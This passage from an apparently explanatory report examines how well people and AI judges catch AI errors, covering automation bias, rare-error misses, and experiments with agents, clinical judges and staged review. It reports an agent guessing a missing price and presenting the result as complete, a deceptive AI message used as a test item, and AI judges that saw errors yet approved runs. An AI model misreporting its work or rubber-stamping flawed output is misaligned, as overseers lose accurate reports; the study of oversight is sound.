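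The sample includes only frauds that someone found, so the 2% is not a catch rate. External auditors also look for errors large enough to distort a company's accounts, and the median fraud cost only $104,000. But the importance of tips should worry anyone who replaces office staff with AI. Much of the protection in a human workplace comes from people who notice something odd while doing another job, and the office loses that protection if nobody else handles the file.

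### Why audits deter people

The prospect of an audit can prevent errors even in work that nobody audits. Someone who would gain $1,000 by approving a false claim, and would lose more than $20,000 if caught, has a financial reason to stay honest even if the office audits only 5% of claims. The economist Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) is a strong test of this effect, an experiment with more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Announcing that the government would certainly audit a project, instead of leaving the usual 4% chance, reduced missing spending by eight percentage points, though much money still disappeared.

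Deterrence works when people know about the audit, care about the penalty and can choose to act differently. It can make a careless examiner concentrate, but it does little to prevent mistakes the examiner can't recognise.

An AI system in ordinary use loses no salary or licence when an auditor finds its mistake, so there is no obvious reason for the audit to improve its next answer. It may react to a warning in its instructions, as Lijo's AI reviewer reacted to the error rates and costs in its instructions, but the warning would have the same effect whether or not anyone carried out the audit. Developers can also use audit findings to retrain the system, but this happens after the fact and covers only errors that someone found. The threat of an audit can still influence the company that supplies the AI and the staff who check it, provided they face some of the consequences of failure.

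### Whether safeguards can add danger

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. Their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and are tightly coupled, meaning trouble spreads before anyone can intervene. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare.

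If Perrow is right, adding safeguards can backfire, because each one is another part that can fail and interact with the rest. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit, engineers added zirconium plates to help control molten fuel in a meltdown. In 1966 a plate came loose, blocked the flow of coolant and caused some of the fuel to melt.

Researchers at Berkeley studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow, including air traffic control and US aircraft carriers. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts describe how young crews with high turnover safely land jets on a crowded deck. The researchers credit continual training, overlapping responsibilities and a willingness to let the person who knows most make the decision, whatever their rank. Even a junior sailor who sees a danger can stop a landing.

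The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). No accident had ever caused a nuclear detonation, which seems to support the high-reliability view, but Sagan found many close calls and organisations that had reasons to hide them instead of learning from them. In 1968, a B-52 carrying four nuclear weapons crashed near Thule air base in Greenland. One of its jobs was to watch the base so that commanders would know whether a loss of contact with the early-warning radar there meant an attack. If the plane had hit the radar, commanders could have mistaken the crash for an attack.

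Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) lists three ways in which backups can increase risk. Two of them, shared failures and people relying on one another, are familiar from double-checking. The third is overcompensation, in which an organisation takes more risks because it feels safer. Suppose the claims office adds a second examiner, which cuts escaped errors from 74 to 27 per 10,000 claims if the two examiners miss errors independently. The managers feel secure and give the AI harder claims, which raises its error rate from 2% to 6%. Now 82 errors per 10,000 claims escape, more than when the office had one examiner and easier claims.

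The record can't easily settle this dispute. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations that had few accidents, so they couldn't show that failed organisations lacked the same habits. Perrow's theory is hard to refute, because a long period without an accident is consistent with accidents being inevitable but rare. Sagan's evidence seems the most telling, since near misses are common enough to study and show how a safeguard can go wrong.

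For AI, Perrow's idea of coupling may be the most useful part of the debate. A claims office can usually hold a payment for a day while someone checks it again, so extra review has a fair chance of helping. When an AI agent changes live software, any damage can spread within seconds, so the company may gain more from releasing changes to a few users at a time and keeping a quick way to undo them than from adding reviewers.

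### How much credit the process deserves

Aviation's procedures improved alongside its engines, instruments, warning systems and flight simulators, so the fall in accidents doesn't measure the effect of the procedures alone. IATA's figures suggest that equipment and surroundings also matter a great deal. From 2021 to 2025, propeller-driven airliners had 3.70 accidents per million flights and jets had 0.98, though the two also fly different routes to different airports. Airlines from Africa had 9.37 accidents per million flights and those from North Asia had 0.18, although the same international standards apply to both. Regions differ in how well they carry out those standards, and the 50-fold gap between these two means that written standards alone guarantee very little safety.

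Regulators also require an airliner's systems to be reliable, instead of expecting the crew to make up for unreliable parts. Any failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing must be extremely improbable, which US and European guidance defines as about once in a billion flight hours. No single fault may cause such a failure, however unlikely the fault is. Regulators based the figure on earlier airliners, which had about one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth caused by faults in aircraft systems. They wanted system faults in new designs to cause no more than one serious accident per 10 million hours. They assumed that a plane might have 100 possible faults that could cause one, which leaves one per billion hours for each.

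If an average flight lasts two hours, the industry has one fatal accident in about 11 million flight hours. The standard for each critical failure is therefore about 90 times stricter than the accident rate for the whole operation. Commercial flying combines people who make three errors per flight with machinery that must be nearly perfect wherever a failure would leave no chance of recovery.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when designers rely on people to correct a system's errors. Boeing added software that could push the plane's nose down based on readings from a single sensor, and its safety analysis assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter a malfunction. On two flights, in 2018 and 2019, the sensor gave false readings and the crews failed to regain control. The crashes killed 346 people.

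These institutions therefore support only the claim that fallible people can keep disasters very rare when most of their errors are harmless or reversible and something much more reliable than a person guards against the rest. That is reassuring about using AI to draft routine letters, but much less so about using it to decide on urgent surgery, unless the office builds an equally strong barrier against wrongful refusals.

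Aviation has also had decades to learn. The fatal-accident rate fell by more than a third in the past ten years alone, from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016. Learning from accidents is still incomplete, since governments finished only 63% of the investigation reports due for 2019 to 2023 in line with their obligations. But airlines make nearly 39 million flights a year and share much of what they learn. The claims office would need more than 300 years to handle that many claims, and its supplier may replace the AI several times in the first few years. The office could learn about rare failures much sooner if insurers pooled their error reports, as airlines do.

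## Experiments on how well people catch AI errors

Most of the catch rates cited so far come from people who checked other people's work. Checking a machine's work could be easier or harder. A reviewer may trust the machine too much or too little, and a good machine makes so few mistakes that the reviewer may stop expecting any. Psychologists studied both problems long before language models existed.

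### Attention, trust and rare targets

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators overlooked signals late in a watch. He asked volunteers to report the occasional double jumps of a pointer moving around a dial, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. Their *vigilance*, the ability to stay alert for rare signals, had declined. But Mackworth's signals lasted only a moment, whereas a reviewer can look at a document for as long as needed. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction for radiologists, who can keep each image on the screen until they are ready to move on. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, cite research suggesting that the decline may not occur when professionals read real mammograms.

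*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny. Researchers first described it in aviation. In the late 1990s, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students fly a simulated aircraft with a computer aid that was usually right. Students tended to overlook problems that the aid failed to report, and some followed its wrong advice even when their instruments contradicted it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls these omission errors and commission errors. An examiner in the claims office would make an omission error by not noticing a missing document that the AI hadn't flagged, and a commission error by refusing a valid claim on the AI's wrong advice.

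The *prevalence effect* is the tendency to miss more targets when targets are rare. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people searching images missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in 100 did. Kunar and colleagues describe two causes: people who seldom find anything give up sooner on each image, and they want stronger evidence before reporting a target.

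*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested for the effect in a hospital. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1% of the cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in one session and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in ordinary work.

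The two settings differed in more than prevalence, because the radiologists knew the second was a test. But the researchers point out that you would expect radiologists to try harder when they believed the patients were real. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) raises another objection: people in laboratory searches often miss rare targets because they respond too fast, and many of these misses disappear when they can correct a hasty answer. This explanation is less convincing for radiologists, who write a report on each case instead of pressing a key.

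### Why rarity matters more as AI improves

At the miss rates Wolfe found, people searching 10,000 images would miss 350 targets if half the images had one, and 30 if 1% did. Targets are 50 times rarer in the second case, but misses fall only about twelvefold. If reviewers of AI output behave similarly, they would miss fewer errors in total with a better AI, but the number missed would fall by a smaller factor than the AI's error rate.

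For very rare errors, the improvement might disappear. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game whose players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If an AI upgrade cut one type of error from 1% of claims to 0.15%, and the examiners' catch rate dropped as the players' did, the number of errors that escape per 10,000 claims would rise from 8 to 11. Similarly, the number of escaped errors stayed constant in Lijo's model of a checker who sensibly saves time.

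This matters even if the AI isn't very good, because each type of error can be rare when errors overall are not. Stephen Mitroff, who worked on the game study, notes that up to 1% of mammograms show cancer but that any particular sign of it can be ten times rarer. If the claims office's 400 monthly errors fall evenly into 40 types, examiners will see each type in only one claim in 1,000.

More reviewers may not solve the problem, because rarity makes all of them more likely to miss errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports experiments in which groups of people judged the same items. Groups mostly did better than individuals, but in one condition where 10% of items were targets, individuals missed more than half of the targets and larger groups did no better. A majority vote misses a target when most of the group misses it, so if three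 people each independently miss 55% of targets, their majority vote misses 57%. An office that reopens a file after any single objection avoids this problem but gets more false alarms.

All this evidence comes from tasks where people look for something in images or sort items into two classes. The size of the effect is much less certain for other kinds of work, such as reading contracts or code.

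### Silent defects in code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, observed 36 people using a coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a visible defect, which caused an automatic test to fail and was identified in a comment. In the last two, it had a silent defect that the test did not catch. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

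Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. Dissanayake and colleagues give no catch rate for the visible defects but write that participants readily identified them. This is to be expected, because nobody could finish a task until its test passed.

In 79% of the cases where participants missed a silent defect, they rated their certainty that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. A manager who asked reviewers how sure they were would therefore learn little about which work needed another look.

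In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test, but in 23 of these the checks were too general to help, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, but they failed to see what it meant in five of these and failed to repair the defect in another four.

In one task, the agent had to add up a gym member's charges and refunds, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Nine of the 12 people who received this defect fixed it. In another task, the code wrongly merged back-to-back classes. Only one of 12 people fixed that defect, although participants spent longer on this task on average.

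Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, though only seven people counted as advanced and six as beginners. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect.

Participants also fixed half of the silent defects that came right after a visible one, but only one in 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people saw the second sequence, so the result is tentative. But it fits the research on rarity, in that people may check less carefully after even one correct task.

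### Flawed advice to doctors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to critically evaluate its output, and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half the doctors received the original suggestions. The other half received suggestions with errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six.

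The doctors with sound advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, and those with partly flawed advice did so in 76.1%. On a broader score for diagnostic reasoning, they scored 84.9% and 73.3%. These averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the second group put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the harm to those who read the bad advice was probably greater.

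The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. Other experiments suggest that it is. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which incorrect advice lowered accuracy well below its level without AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports another experiment, in which a systematically biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%, also below their baseline.

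Experienced reviewers catch more AI errors than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

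*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used an AI's own mistakes instead of planted ones. In the study, 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI's answers with sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

That is a large gain over doctors working alone, but the doctors added more errors to the AI's answers than they removed. The AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the doctors ended up with the right answer in 31 of those, or 34%. In another 67 decisions, the AI was right and the doctor's final answer was wrong. The AI alone would have been right 87.5% of the time, about five percentage points more often than the doctors with its help.

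The doctors were fairly good at rejecting bad advice that looked unsupported. When they started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the cited sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. Sources were still a useful guide overall, because the AI was right much more often when the doctors thought a source supported it. But a reviewer who relies on apparent support will be worst at catching wrong answers that come with plausible evidence.

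### The same mistake with an AI label

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, separated the effect of trust in AI from the effect of the quality of its work. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. A list marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect, so a teacher could easily work out the fair grade, which was 8 for some exercises and 2 for others. The researchers chose at random whether to tell teachers that a colleague or an AI had proposed the 5. The teachers then gave their own grade.

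Teachers deferred more to the AI than to a colleague only when the proposed grade was too low. In that case, their final grades were an average of 1.38 points from the fair grade if they thought the proposal came from a colleague and 1.58 points if they thought it came from an AI. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the proposed grade was too high, the average gaps were 1.93 points for a colleague and 1.81 for an AI, a difference that could easily be chance.

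In *AI blind spot*, a summary from Monash Business School, Megalokonomou suggests a reason: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The evidence for this is mixed, because the researchers asked about competence only after the teachers had graded, and teachers rated the AI's ability lower than a colleague's whether the grade was harsh or lenient. The effect seemed strongest among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, but the differences between these groups are uncertain.

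The label also seems to matter less than seeing a proposed grade at all. The proposed grade was always three points off. Even when teachers thought a colleague had given it, they left nearly half of the error in place if the grade was too harsh and almost two thirds if it was too lenient. Some of this may be deliberate, since several teachers commented that they take illness or learning difficulties into account. Still, the result suggests that when reviewers see a proposed answer first, much of the weakness of their check has nothing to do with AI.

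### Whether people improve on the AI

Review is supposed to make the final result better than the AI's output. Testing this requires comparing the reviewed result with the AI's output alone, but many experiments compare people who have AI help with people who don't. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combine both kinds of study, updating their 2024 meta-analysis.

The 2024 version covered 370 comparisons, mostly with older kinds of AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. For the new version, AI agents search for experiments with generative AI, read them and extract the results. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard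 deviations, and worse than the better of the two, by 0.35.

The loss counts against the hope that review can make up for imperfect AI. It implies that where the AI outperforms people, they spoil more good output on average than they repair bad output, as the dermatology doctors did. But only 171 of the comparisons tested the AI alone, the results vary greatly between experiments, and many of the experiments involve people working with an AI in ways other than reviewing its output. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that their agents may have misread some papers. An average score can hide what matters most in high-stakes work, because a reviewer who adds several trivial errors and stops one fatal one lowers the score but may still be worth having.

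Trials with doctors mostly fit the pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with an AI's opinion than with conventional resources, whether the AI's opinion came first or second. Neither arrangement clearly did better than the AI alone.

People add more when they are better at the task than the AI. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, studied how well teams assess whether social science research can be reproduced. Teams that used AI as an assistant did better than teams that let it lead, but no better than teams without it. Vaccaro and colleagues also find better results when people and AI handle different parts of a task, although they caution that other features of those experiments may explain this.

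People can also trust AI too little. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they overrated their own judgement. Yet they put in less effort when the AI was confident. The dermatology doctors followed wrong advice in about a third of the cases where they had initially been right, and rejected correct advice in about a third of the cases where they had initially been wrong.

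### From the laboratory to real work

In most of these experiments, wrong outputs were far more common than in the claims office, where the AI gets 2% to 4% of claims wrong.

| Experiment | Wrong AI outputs | Right result when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Programming tasks (Dissanayake and colleagues) | 4 of 6 | 39% (silent defects only) |
| Written medical cases (Qazi and colleagues) | 3 of 6 | about 62% (estimated) |
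| Mammograms (Dratsch and colleagues) | 12 of 50 | 20% to 46% |
| Dermatology questions (Chanda and colleagues) | 92 of 736 | 34% |

These catch rates are low, and they are probably still overestimates because errors were so common in the experiments. In the hospital study by Evans and colleagues, radiologists were 2.5 times as likely to miss a cancer in ordinary work as in a test where half the cases had one. Suppose the claims office tests its examiners on a batch in which half the proposals are wrong, and they catch 75% of the errors. If they are also 2.5 times as likely to miss an error in ordinary work, their real catch rate is about 38%, and they miss 250 of the AI's 400 monthly errors instead of 100. The factor for claims may well differ, but an office that plants errors densely to measure its reviewers should expect the test to overstate their catch rate.

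Low stakes probably bias the results in the other direction. One participant told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks felt unimportant, so they didn't need much effort. In an experiment by Kunar and colleagues, untrained volunteers looking for cancers in mammograms missed fewer after reading about the medical importance of the task. Doctors and claims examiners have stronger reasons to be careful, though they may have less time per case than people in a laboratory.

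Review may add more in practice than it did in these trials. Most of the programmers rated themselves as intermediate, and professional reviewers would presumably catch more. The radiologists and dermatology doctors were qualified and working in their own field, but they lacked much of their usual information. A doctor in a clinic can question the patient or order another test, and may know something the AI does not, whereas the experimenters gave the doctors and the AI the same written question.

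Another limit is that both experiments used AI models well behind the best of late 2026. Qazi and colleagues used suggestions from GPT-4o, and Chanda and colleagues used the open model Llama 4 Scout. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to catch. The dermatology doctors rejected answers that looked unsupported in 23 of 25 cases, but answers with plausible sources in only 8 of 23. If progress mainly removes the first kind, a larger share of the remaining mistakes will resemble the second, and the catch rate will fall even if reviewers work as hard as before.

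## Experiments on improving the review

The claims office needs its examiners to catch 97.5% of the AI's errors, and none of the human reviewers tested so far caught that many. Researchers have tried to raise the catch rate by redesigning what reviewers see, giving them AI help, replacing them with another AI and changing the procedure. Some of these changes raise it, but others that look helpful have no effect or lower it.

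### A clearer display

An AI agent that works alone for several minutes leaves a long record of its steps, including any mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check such records. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web and runs code. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

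In the first study, participants gave the agent several jobs at once. One was to calculate how much a family would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes. Ten of the 12 completed answers were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and guessed it, and only three participants noticed. One participant said, "I'm just gonna trust it," despite seeing that the agent wasn't using the official website.

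The second study compared three ways of summarising the record. Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They spent nearly nine minutes per answer with the checklist, compared with six and a half with the others. Each type of summary was tested on different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

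For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the agent's ordinary display and linked each requirement to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants judged 72.9% of answers correctly with the ordinary display and 77.1% with the new one, a difference of two answers out of 48. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display, so the gain came entirely from participants mistaking fewer correct answers for wrong ones.

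The new display did save time. Participants who found an error took 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But it also raised participants' average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

In Lijo's model of checking, a checker who searches faster misses fewer errors, provided they stay as suspicious as before. The new display may have made people less suspicious. It put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent reported as complete, even when the report was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the ticks may have contributed to the extra confidence. They also note that many participants used the web to do the task themselves, which could have hidden a real difference between the displays. With only 12 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

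### Help from an AI

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) tested AI help on a much larger scale. The 416 participants, recruited online, made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items. They decided, for example, whether a household robot should carry out an instruction, or whether an AI's message was deceptive. The researchers chose tasks on which AI models make many mistakes, so the error rates are far higher than in the claims office.

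Three people judged each item without help, another three judged it with help from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and another three judged it with help from Gemini 3 Flash. Claude offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. Gemini split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. The researchers took the most common answer in each group as that group's answer.

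| Kind of help | Human accuracy, all items | When the AI was wrong | When the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | up 7.3 points |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | up 11.5 points |

With either kind of help, people agreed with the AI more often when it was right and corrected it less often when it was wrong. The overall averages don't show this, so a manager who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that Gemini's help had worked, even though people corrected about 40% fewer errors with it.

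These comparisons are observational. The researchers collected the three sets of judgements in separate online studies, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random. Differences between the groups may therefore explain some of the drop.

Still, the details suggest that people were relying on the AI. On the deception test, Sonnet sometimes ranked a wrong answer first but also listed the right one. In these cases, people who picked a listed answer picked the right one only 11% of the time, even though they couldn't see the ranking. On a test of cultural knowledge, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the smaller questions, so people mostly reviewed its answers instead of supplying their own.

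In one item, an AI assumed that a user was male and told them that their demographic group was less likely to have eating disorders. It then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three people who worked without help recognised this as deceptive. Sonnet's suggestions included the right answer, but two of the three people who saw them answered incorrectly.

Help also cost time. On some tasks people took much longer with it, and the extra time did not reliably make them more accurate.

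An assistant could show people the evidence and withhold its conclusion. Shi and colleagues cite a fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues in which people who saw search results without the AI's verdict relied on the AI more appropriately. Shi and colleagues consider the approach promising but did not test it.

### Choosing between the person and the AI

People working without help were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the items, or about 500. Among the household-robot tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. If someone could always tell whose answer to use, accuracy would rise from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%.

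But Sonnet was right and people were wrong on another 15.5% of items, so always preferring the human answer would make things worse. The researchers tried *routing*, which uses a rule to choose between the human's answer and the AI's for each item. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–AI pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points lower than using the more accurate of the two alone. For Sonnet paired with unaided people, the best rule gained 0.9 points across all the test items, while perfect routing would have gained 12.

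Routing failed mainly because confidence is a poor guide to who is right. Between a right answer and a wrong one picked at random, Sonnet was more confident in the right one 73% of the time and Gemini 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. For people, whose confidence was measured by how much the three of them agreed, the figure was 64%.

The AI's wrong answers were also often consistent. On the unsafe robot tasks, one rule ignored 39 human corrections because Sonnet had given the same wrong answer all five times the researchers asked. Another rule sent 83 extra items to people, who fixed 17 of the AI's errors but added 16 new ones.

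This is a problem for staged review. If the claims office sends an examiner only the claims that the AI marks as low-confidence, nobody will look at its mistakes on the rest.

### AI reviewers

A second AI could review every claim at little cost, but different models tend to make the same mistakes. Shi and colleagues measured this on a scale where 0 means two sources are wrong together only as often as chance predicts, and 1 means they are always wrong on the same items. The correlation was 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini and 0.41 between a model and a group of three people. Gemini and the human groups were almost equally accurate overall, but the study's figures imply that Gemini was right on about 24% of the test items that Sonnet got wrong, and the human groups on about 37%.

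Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, found a similar overlap in medical work. Ghafouri took 193 correct runs in a simulated hospital records system, 137 by AI agents and 56 scripted, and made 416 copies with one planted error each, such as the wrong patient, a tenfold overdose or a skipped blood test. Six AI models then judged the originals and the copies. Each model's score was the share of faulty copies it flagged minus the share of correct originals it flagged, so flagging everything would score 0 and perfect judgment would score 1.

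When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they scored about 0 and flagged 56% of the correct runs. When they also saw the agent's actions and reasoning and the patient data it had retrieved, they averaged 0.75. Adding more judges helped much less, because their errors largely overlapped. The best judge scored 0.81, and all six together scored about 0.85.

Adding a different kind of checker worked much better. A program with fixed rules, such as requiring a blood test before certain orders, caught 71% of the planted errors. A majority of the AI judges caught 87%. Together, the two methods caught 97%, close to the 96% we would expect if their misses were unrelated. The judges caught all of the wrong drug, test and referral codes, while the program caught none. The program caught 70% of the misreported values, but the judges caught only 35%.

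A catch rate of 97% is almost what the claims office needs, but the rate would probably be lower in practice, because the tasks were short and Ghafouri planted errors of eight known types, whereas real errors may not break any written rule. Of the correct runs, Ghafouri kept only those that had passed the same program, so we can't tell from the experiment how often the program would flag good work. The AI judges did raise false alarms. If 1% of runs were faulty, only a quarter of the best judge's warnings would point to a real error.

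Some judges noticed an error and still called the run safe. Ghafouri read 40 explanations from judges that had called a run safe, and in nine of them the judge acknowledged that a reported value contradicted the patient's record.

*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models in a more senior role, turning reports from people or other agents into a decision. In one test, eight models acted as judges in real US Supreme Court cases. The researchers planted a false fact in one side's argument but left the correct version in the case record. Only 2.9% of rulings repeated the false fact as true, though the models may sometimes have remembered the case instead of checking the record.

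However, only 9% of rulings openly corrected the mistake. The share rose to 25% when the instructions spelled out a judge's duties. Most of the other rulings either stated the correct fact without mentioning the mistake or left the matter out. An AI reviewer that behaves like this may produce a correct result, but the office won't learn that the first AI made a mistake.

The models did worse when they had to weigh the quality of an argument. In another test, they decided whether to accept a scientific paper after seeing three vague reviews that opposed the journal or conference's real decision and one detailed review that supported it. The models followed the vague majority 48% of the time. Part of that reflects their own reading of the paper, because models that saw no reviews disagreed with the real decision 31% of the time. When their duties were spelled out, the models followed the vague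 majority only 28% of the time, but they also went against the majority more often when its reviews were detailed.

In the staged review, one agent made a recommendation and a second made the final decision. With the basic instructions, the second agent agreed with the first in 933 of 944 cases, so the extra stage rarely changed the decision. The staged review was cheap, however. Xie and colleagues spent about $3,000 on more than 12,000 runs across all their tests, or roughly 25 cents a run.

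### Answering first

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that makes people think before they accept an answer. The claims office could hide the AI's proposal until the examiner has entered a decision, or ask the examiner to write why the proposal might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" have the same purpose.

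Experiments on improving review have had encouraging but mixed results. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), forcing functions reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make a single decision. Five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. But three kinds of forcing function failed to help 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, especially those who don't enjoy demanding thought. The methods that most reduce overreliance are often ones people find frustrating or cumbersome.

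The best real-world comparison of blind and non-blind review is still the Dutch mammogram study, in which hiding the first radiologist's decision from the second led to more detected cancers. It is still unclear whether reviewers would gain as much from giving their own answer before seeing an AI's.

Answering first is also not enough if the reviewer can then switch to the AI's answer. The dermatology doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study answered first, but they still abandoned about a third of their correct answers after receiving wrong advice. To benefit from the examiner's first answer, an office should record it and have someone else settle any disagreement with the AI.

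The main drawback is that each claim takes 30 minutes instead of 12. The office can't spend that long on every claim, but it could for the 200 urgent-surgery claims it gets each month. Those would take 100 hours instead of 40, plus the time to settle disagreements.

### Planting errors

In theory, seeded errors give reviewers a reason to stay careful when the AI is rarely wrong. They might also counteract the prevalence effect, since reviewers who see more errors should expect more. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, with students who searched screens of letters for a rare T or O.

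In one of the experiments, 32 students saw 150 ordinary screens, with and without 50 extra screens that contained a planted target. After each extra screen, the computer showed them where the target was. The students found 75.6% of the targets on the ordinary screens when the extra screens were included, compared with 68.0% when they were not. False alarms did not rise significantly.

Eye tracking showed that the students were quicker to look at letters resembling the target that the researchers had planted most often, but didn't look at more letters. In another experiment, with 160 students, planting only one kind of target didn't help students find the other kind. So planted errors can direct attention to known types of mistake, but an office can't use them to prepare examiners for a type that nobody has thought of.

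The improvement also required planting enough targets to double the share of screens with a target from 20% to 40%. To double the share of wrong proposals from 4% to 8%, the claims office would have to add about 435 faulty claims a month. At 12 minutes each, reviewing these would add 87 hours, or about 4%, to the examiners' present 2,000 hours.

Other results are less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to help people find rare targets, including making them respond more slowly and having them work in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases into breast screening did not improve the catch rate over double screening. Rewards may help a little. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*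 found that people detected rare targets better when some targets earned larger rewards than others, though how often a target appeared mattered more than the size of its reward.

Airports have the most practical experience with planted errors. Their X-ray systems sometimes add a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag, then notify the screener that the item was fake. Many countries require this. At many airports that follow EU rules, screeners who catch too few of the fake threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

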